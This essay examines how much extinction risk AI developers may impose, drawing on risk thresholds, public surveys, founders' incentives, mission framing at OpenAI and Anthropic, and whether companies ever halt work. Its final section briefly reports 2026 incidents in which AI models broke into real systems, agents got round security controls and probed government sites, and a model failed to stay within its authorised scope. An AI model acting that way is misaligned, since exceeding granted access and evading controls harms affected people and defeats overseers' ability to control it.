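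Papadatos (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies using principles from aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks set out how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure the companies' written promises, and a company could be safer or more dangerous in practice than those promises suggest.

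Researchers also asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that for 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. MIT Sloan reports that for five, the experts thought the chance would still exceed 10 per cent after reasonable and affordable precautions, and it describes such risks as far above standard thresholds. But a "catastrophe" in this study could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

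### Aaronson's 2 per cent and repeated releases

Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2 per cent is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit. Häggström explains that Aaronson considers the risk worth taking because much else threatens humanity without advanced AI, and AI will, he hopes, protect us. The experts mentioned earlier put the chance of extinction this century at 6 per cent. If AI removed all of that danger, a 2 per cent gamble would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century from 94 to 98 per cent. But the experts' 6 per cent apparently includes the risk from AI, and waiting might make the gamble safer.

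Häggström puts his own Faust parameter far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the risk he thinks companies are running now, without giving an exact figure. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

If everyone had to agree on a limit to the risk, the most cautious person in the world would set it. Under majority rule, the limit would match the median opinion, and about half of humanity would have preferred a stricter one.

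A limit must also specify what it covers. If it allows a 2 per cent risk for each new model and five companies each release two models a year, the combined risk of extinction would exceed 50 per cent after 35 releases, which would take three and a half years. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry only about 0.06 per cent. Risk also adds up across companies if the limit applies to each company separately. If five companies each took a total risk of 2 per cent, humanity would face a risk of 9.6 per cent.

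These calculations treat the risk of each release as independent of the others. But much of the danger may depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether today's safety methods work on very capable systems. Each safe release would then be evidence that they do, and the total risk would be lower than calculated. That evidence is limited because later models are more capable than the ones that have proved safe.

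### What the public would accept

A survey of 933 Australians provides the most direct evidence about how much risk people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

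In an earlier example, superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, and the break-even risk was 33 per cent. Half of the respondents therefore rejected a gamble that the calculation strongly favours. This somewhat supports Häggström's guess that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk, though he was imagining a life of 1,000 years, and the survey offered only 20 extra years.

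Eighty per cent of the Australian respondents also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported delays of up to 50 years. If catastrophe meant extinction, the ten-year delay would prevent about 360 million expected deaths, but about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time. If an immediate launch could save most of them, as Bostrom's models assume, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. The respondents may care about more than the lifespans of people alive today, or may doubt that AI would save so many. Noetel does not mention deaths caused by waiting when describing the question, and telling respondents about them might have changed the answers.

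Noetel also reports that 94 per cent of respondents want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. He calculates that the risk experts see in AI is at least 4,000 times higher, which would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year. That average reflects a small chance of an enormous disaster. It is unclear whether respondents were thinking of human extinction or of everyday products.

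Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 on whether to build superintelligence at all. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

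Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent or so said that developers should first confirm that it can be controlled and made safe. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Fifty-eight per cent called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, and 66 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to. The latter share was 79 per cent among people who knew most about what AI can already do and 48 per cent among those who knew least.

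The survey did not ask how much risk would be acceptable. Respondents could have chosen to wait for proof of safety whether they expected it next year or thought it impossible. The results come from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and the remark about months or weeks may have alarmed some respondents. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Respondents rated these policies separately and could support both.

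People who fear extinction from AI do not necessarily make it a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. These voters may think they can do nothing about the risk, or may not fully believe what they told the pollster. Politicians have little reason to act on a fear that does not affect how people vote, but a company cannot treat the low priority these voters give AI as consent to the risk.

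### When the decision-maker has more to gain

The taxi driver is in the car too and would die with his passengers. AI leaders would also die if their technology killed everyone, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they could gain much more than other people if it succeeded.

Let B be the extra wealth and fame that success would bring to the person who builds superintelligence. The break-even risk for everyone else is 1 − N/V, but for the builder it is

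1 − N/(V + B).

If N is 90 and V is 100, most people should refuse any risk above 10 per cent. If B is 50, the builder gains by going ahead at any risk below 40 per cent. An older builder who hopes to escape ageing may want to accept an even higher risk.

The desire to be first makes the conflict worse, because most of the fame goes to whoever succeeds first. Imagine a founder who cares only about being first and thinks each year of waiting brings a 50 per cent chance of losing the race. If safety research lowers the extinction risk by 10 per cent a year, then under the simplified waiting rule he should launch once the risk falls to 83 per cent. Hardly anyone is that single-minded, but even a weaker desire to be first makes waiting less attractive.

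Häggström thinks Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, though he has admitted that speculating about other people's psychology is risky. He notes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Such distrust can be sincere and still lead people to a conclusion that benefits them. In the American survey, 52 per cent of people working in AI supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in any other group that Bryson Gillette highlighted. They may understand the technology better than others or expect to gain more from it.

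A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Even if preventing a death is worth only $1 million, a tenth of the figure US agencies use, a 2 per cent extinction risk is an expected harm of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year at market exchange rates. No company could pay that, and after extinction nobody would be left to claim it. The experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the study of 24 AI risks, thought that users and other affected people were the most vulnerable, while developers and governing bodies had the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

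### Risks that people already impose on each other

Decker thinks it would be hypocritical to oppose AI merely because it puts other people's lives at risk. People who drive to work may run someone over, people who talk to each other may pass on the flu, and people who play outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Since everyone accepts some such risks, he argues, the only question is how much risk is acceptable. He thinks anyone who argues about the numbers has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter.

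Häggström agrees that nobody can avoid imposing risks. He notes that even crossing a street could set off a chain of events leading to a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. But people can care about the size of a risk without believing that only results matter. A contractualist can allow driving because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and the public can change the rules.

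Driving, however, is riskier than most people realise. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or one in 8,500, which adds up to nearly 1 per cent over a lifetime. Half of the Australians rejected a risk of catastrophe of about that size. Road deaths happen separately and leave the rest of humanity alive, which may justify treating them differently from extinction. Even if it doesn't, a 10 per cent extinction risk is more than ten times the lifetime risk of dying on the roads.

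### People who die while others wait

Defenders of the gamble can also argue that delaying AI imposes a risk without consent. People die every day, and nobody asked them whether to postpone a technology that might have saved them. Decker believes that advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent everyone's death. If anyone may veto building it, others could claim the right to veto a delay, and then neither building nor delaying would be permissible.

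Critics can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, so a company that launches a deadly system does something worse than one that holds back and lets people die of causes it did not create. This answer is less convincing as a defense of a government that bans AI, because the government stops others from attempting a rescue, like a regulator who keeps a promising drug from a dying patient. But a patient who takes an untested drug risks only his own life, whereas someone who wants superintelligence to save him needs everyone else to take the risk too.

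Decker thinks the preferences of people alive now should decide, and he believes they would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. The benefit in the Australian survey was much smaller, so the results do not show that he is wrong. But if people's preferences should decide, developers need to find out what people prefer before launching.

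## Whether a beneficial mission makes risky work look virtuous

Companies that build frontier AI describe their work as a service to humanity. This framing may be sincere and even accurate, but it could also lead people to admire a risk they would condemn in an ordinary business. Suppose one founder accepts a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in order to get rich, and another accepts the same chance in order to cure disease. Most people would think better of the second, although both put everyone in the same danger.

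This change in attitude could come about in four steps:

1. The company names all of humanity as the beneficiary of its work.
2. Because AI would save lives, not building it counts as letting people die.
3. The extinction risk becomes a cost that the builder accepts for other people's sake.
4. The builder becomes a rescuer, and anyone who objects is obstructing a rescue.

Wanting to benefit humanity is harmless in itself, but the reasoning goes wrong if people treat not building AI as if it would kill everyone. That sets N, the value of not building, to zero in the break-even condition p < 1 − N/V, which makes any risk short of certain extinction acceptable. It ignores the years people would still live without AI and the options of waiting or building something safer.

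Calling an AI developer a rescuer also obscures who bears the risk. A firefighter risks her own life to save people from a burning house, while an AI developer risks the lives of the people he hopes to save, most of whom are in no immediate danger. He is more like a surgeon, who also risks the lives of the people he is trying to help and isn't reckless just because some operations kill. A good purpose can make a risk worth taking, but that depends on the benefit, the risk and the alternatives, not on how the developer sees himself.

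### The mission in company documents

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It adds that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* includes among the company's principles building a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. OpenAI also refers to its mission when recruiting. Under the heading of careers, *Our vision for the future of AGI* says that developing "safe and beneficial AI" requires people from many disciplines, which presents the work as useful but not heroic.

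According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017 gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit and helping the world build safe AI. In 2021 the mission changed from helping the world build AI to building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. The 2022 and 2023 filings added that the AI should do so "safely". The 2024 filing dropped that word and a promise that a need for financial return would not constrain the company.

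Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the latest change, thinks it signals that profit now has priority over safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence of a change in priorities by itself, because the new mission is almost identical to the one in the 2018 Charter. Gioino reports that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in the texts she reproduces it appears only for 2022 and 2023, and the older ones mention "safe" AI instead.

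The shift from helping people to building AGI matters more for mission framing. In 2025, legal and AI experts, representatives of non-profit organisations and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's restructuring in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *OpenAI's Proposed Corporate Restructuring*. They argued that "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission". A delay or another company's success can serve a mission to make AGI benefit everyone, but stopping is a failure if the mission is to build AGI. OpenAI's Charter partly supports the letter, since OpenAI says there that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to make AGI benefit everyone. But OpenAI also claims in the Charter that it has to be at the cutting edge, because policy work and advocacy would not be enough.

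Company documents rarely describe a decision not to build AI as letting people die. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* comes closest, arguing that because "the upside of AGI is so great", it is neither possible nor desirable for society to permanently stop developing AGI. This is a version of the expected-value argument without numbers. It rules out a permanent ban but is compatible with a long pause.

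Other documents suggest the opposite. *Built for broad benefit*, a June 2026 plan by Altman and Pachocki, compares AI to electricity, which it partly credits for a 23-year rise in the average lifespan. Yet it also calls for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries instead of years or decades. That preference is hard to reconcile with counting each day of delay as 170,000 avoidable deaths.

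Anthropic presents itself more as a safeguard against careless developers than as a source of cures for disease. It trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values it wants the model to have. In it, the company admits that it is building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. The bet depends on powerful AI coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, but, as Amodei concedes, a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

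The constitution also contains admissions that fit poorly with a heroic self-image. Anthropic thinks that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It still takes full responsibility for its actions, and it apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm, in case Claude's interests matter morally. These admissions suggest that the company can see what could go wrong despite its belief in the mission. But they can also make building AI seem a regrettable necessity, without changing what the company does.

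Anthropic calls its commercial success "central to our mission" because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. That may be true, but by this reasoning almost anything profitable can count as serving the mission. Lawfare asks whether Anthropic could sustain its approach if it had to follow OpenAI into mass consumer products. In his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the researcher Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic's 2023 essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom have strong reasons to speed up. Anthropic does concede in the essay that its expectation of rapid progress may reflect a bias from working on AI, but that concession concerns forecasting and does not address financial incentives.

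### Experiments on framing and moral justification

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral justification" for making harmful conduct acceptable by presenting it as serving a worthy purpose. Scott Wiltermuth tested a similar idea in *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011). In four experiments, people were more likely to overstate their performance on a task when they shared the reward with someone else, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept it all. In three of the experiments, sharing the reward also made the lie seem less unethical to them. This is the closest laboratory parallel to justifying risky work by its mission, though telling small lies for small sums is very different from risking extinction.

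Wording can also affect how experts judge deadly risks. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked 1,153 patients, students and doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and 34 are alive five years later. Others read the same information stated as deaths, with 10 patients dying during surgery and 66 dead within five years. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but only 22 in 100 survive for five years. Amos Tversky, one of the researchers, later reported with Daniel Kahneman that 18 per cent of respondents chose radiation after reading about survival, compared with 44 per cent after reading about deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

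By analogy, a 75 per cent chance that AI goes really well may sound more acceptable than a 25 per cent chance that it goes really badly. Amodei gave both figures when he made that estimate. But McNeil's experiment varied only the wording of the odds, so it does not show that a noble purpose has the same effect.

Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is closer to the claim that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Only 28 per cent took the gamble. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78 per cent took it. People took more risk when they thought about unavoidable deaths, and reminding an audience that all of them are already dying may have a similar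 effect. The finding has held up reasonably well in a replication with more than 6,000 participants, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2014, which found an effect of d = 0.60, about half the original 1.13. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The evidence is much weaker for moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good, or who think of themselves as good, later feel freer to behave badly. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues reported that people who had written about themselves using positive words gave an average of $1.07 to charity, while those who had used negative words gave $5.30. Irene Blanken and her colleagues failed in three attempts to replicate effects from that paper, the last with 940 participants. Their 2015 review of 91 studies still found an average effect of 0.31. But journals are more likely to publish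 positive results, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the average to 0.18 and another to about zero.

Moral licensing would also be an imperfect explanation for what happens at AI companies, because it concerns a good deed followed by a separate bad one. Framing a project around its mission would instead make the project look good even though the danger is part of that same project.

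No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI researchers accept more risk when they think of their work as a mission. An experimenter could present a project with the same benefits and risks to two groups of researchers, describe it to one as a humanitarian effort and to the other as a business, and ask each group for the highest extinction risk it would accept. Until someone does this, the claim that mission framing affects their judgement rests on analogy.

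### Interviews and surveys

The journalist Jasmine Sun has done something like an ethnography of Silicon Valley's AI scene. She went to its parties and conferences and interviewed people off the record, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a podcast episode with her. Some researchers told Sun they were building AI despite thinking it might kill everyone. One man believed that superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do. Sun doubts that this view is common at AI companies. Anyone who holds it doesn't need a mission to benefit humanity, because they don't see humanity's replacement as a disaster.

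Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had earlier interviewed AI researchers about how they perceived the risks. Interviews can reveal the reasons people give, but not whether they would have judged the risk differently at a company without a beneficial mission.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which researchers described what worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent of 3,718 answers named existential risk, and the share was similar in universities and industry. If an inspiring mission made company researchers less afraid of extinction, we might expect them to mention it less often than academics do. But so few answers named it that the survey could easily miss a difference, and most industry researchers don't work for frontier companies.

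Biologists have had a similar dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. According to *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy* (2022), the scientists who ran these experiments said that their critics overstated the chance of a laboratory escape, so their defense was that p was small. Some AI researchers who continue their work say that p is large, so they need a different defense.

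### What employees say

One such researcher is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in the double digits and thought that Anthropic might play an important part in such a disaster. He joined anyway, hoping to help shape Claude's character. He evidently saw the danger despite the mission, but he could still be wrong about how much good he can do there.

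The anonymous-looking forum debate about such decisions has a more hostile side.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good, partly because methods for controlling a model also make it easier to sell. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its 2023 essay. It says people in the field dispute whether training models on human feedback, which has commercial value, was "really" safety research, though Anthropic believes it was.

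Two of Carlsmith's colleagues spoke out in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger wrote Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, an explanation that doesn't include the benefits of AI.

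Coxon thought the mission worked differently at the two companies he had known. At OpenAI, he wrote, staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic they understood the risks well, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but had noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His account suggests that fear of worse developers, like the promise of cures, can make building AI feel like a duty.

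Many employees who stayed have asked for a way to slow down. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,300. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

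The signatories use AI's benefits as a reason for caution. "To realize AI's potential", they write in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, society may need the option to buy time. Someone who believed that every delay kills people would be unlikely to use AI's benefits to argue for that option. But signing committed them to little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz (thezvi), who strongly supports the statement, likewise describes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare for future coordination.

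### Heroism, pay and competition

Häggström accuses Amodei of seeing himself as a superhero who leads humanity along a narrow path to a glorious future, and thinks someone with that self-image might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else. He bases the accusation on the last paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*. But in that paragraph Amodei credits humanity, not himself or his company, with the strength to prevail "when put in the darkest circumstances", so it is weak evidence about Amodei's character.

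Defenders say the mission is sincere and attracts cautious people, who make Anthropic safer than it would otherwise be. Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith are evidence that it attracts people who take extinction seriously. But sincere people can still judge badly. Häggström warns that intelligence does not protect against motivated reasoning, and someone who sincerely wants to save the world may find it especially hard to conclude that they should stop.

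In his 2025 paper, Häggström offers four explanations for why companies continue despite the risk:

- they believe that someone else would build the technology anyway;
- they think humanity will be better off if they build it before anyone else does;
- they are confident that they can solve the alignment problem in time;
- they respond to short-term commercial incentives.

He thinks all of these contribute. Mission framing is most relevant to the belief that humanity needs one particular company to win, because that belief makes beating a competitor seem like a public service. Several companies have believed this about themselves, and at most one of them can be right.

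Pay is a simpler explanation. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001 per cent stake would be worth $20 million. An employee with that much to gain has a strong reason to believe the work is good. The money did not keep Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although Axios notes that he still owned shares in OpenAI. But his resignation is weak evidence of how money affects employees who stay.

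Status probably matters too, especially to founders, but it is hard to separate from the mission because people admire those who seem to be saving lives.

Competition best explains why a company continues the work once it is in the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading developers as agreeing that progress may soon have to slow, but as unable to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Häggström calls going ahead in this situation anti-social, and insists that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it. The mission may still explain why many of these people entered the race.

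### Whether the mission ever stops the work

Nobody can read a founder's motives directly, but outsiders can check how a mission affects decisions. If it guides a company, it should sometimes forbid something that the company would otherwise want to do. Three questions help to find out:

- Has the company stated a level of risk at which it will stop?
- Has it ever stopped?
- What did stopping cost?

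In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is a good test of whether OpenAI cares more about humanity than about winning, but it depends on another project's progress, so it would not apply if AGI became too dangerous for anyone to build.

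Companies have also written safety frameworks that tie specific precautions to specific capabilities. According to Häggström, under the first version of OpenAI's framework, the company rated each model's dangerous abilities from low to critical, and the rating determined whether it could release the model. These frameworks set limits on what a model can do, but they don't set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction. He adds that testing a model already requires giving staff inside the company access to it.

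Anthropic's 2023 essay goes further in principle. Anthropic wrote that if safety proved essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and its own role would be to provide the evidence and "sound the alarm". It warned that such a world might look safe until very powerful systems existed, and that developers should assume they could be in one unless they had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a demanding standard, but the essay does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

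Both companies have in fact held back work:

| Case | What the company held back | Reason | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude, 2022 | Public release | Priority for safety research | A chance to be early in the chatbot market |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Incidents in which models broke into real systems | Slower progress |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Slower progress |
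| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents that got round security controls | Slower progress, for an unknown time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Revenue from a new model |

The first case is the best evidence that the mission affects what Anthropic does, because no scandal or regulator seems to have forced the company to wait. Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and says it began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and the company was much smaller then and had less to lose.

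Nolan reports that both companies paused some training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Nolan adds that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. These pauses show that incidents can stop the work, but they don't show that the companies paused because of their mission, since a company worried about lawsuits or its share price might well have done the same.

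They do count against the idea that OpenAI's leaders regard delay as mass killing. But even someone who regarded it that way should accept a two-week pause if it lowered the extinction risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

The later pause has a clearer condition for resuming. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. OpenAI will decide when it has met that condition.

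Giving up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's own tests, which makes it a stronger case than a pause that followed an attack. However, a company that shelves the release of a dangerous model can still run risks by using it internally, since some of the year's worst incidents happened during internal training and testing.

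A pause or delay that a government imposes on a company is not evidence about the company's mission. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it, according to Fortune (2026).

The clearest failure to keep to a stated limit is Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is consistent with the calculated bet, because pausing alone might leave the total risk unchanged if a rival would take over at once and behave no better.

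But the exception is very broad. Bostrom estimates that leads are currently only a few months, so Anthropic may seldom have one it considers significant. Taken literally, the policy sets no upper limit on the risk Anthropic would accept while a competitor is close behind. Amodei has since said that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In August it paused part of its training for several weeks, which shows that it can hold back work without a binding pledge. But it has not yet had to show whether it would stop entirely, for as long as safety required, and let a competitor take the lead.
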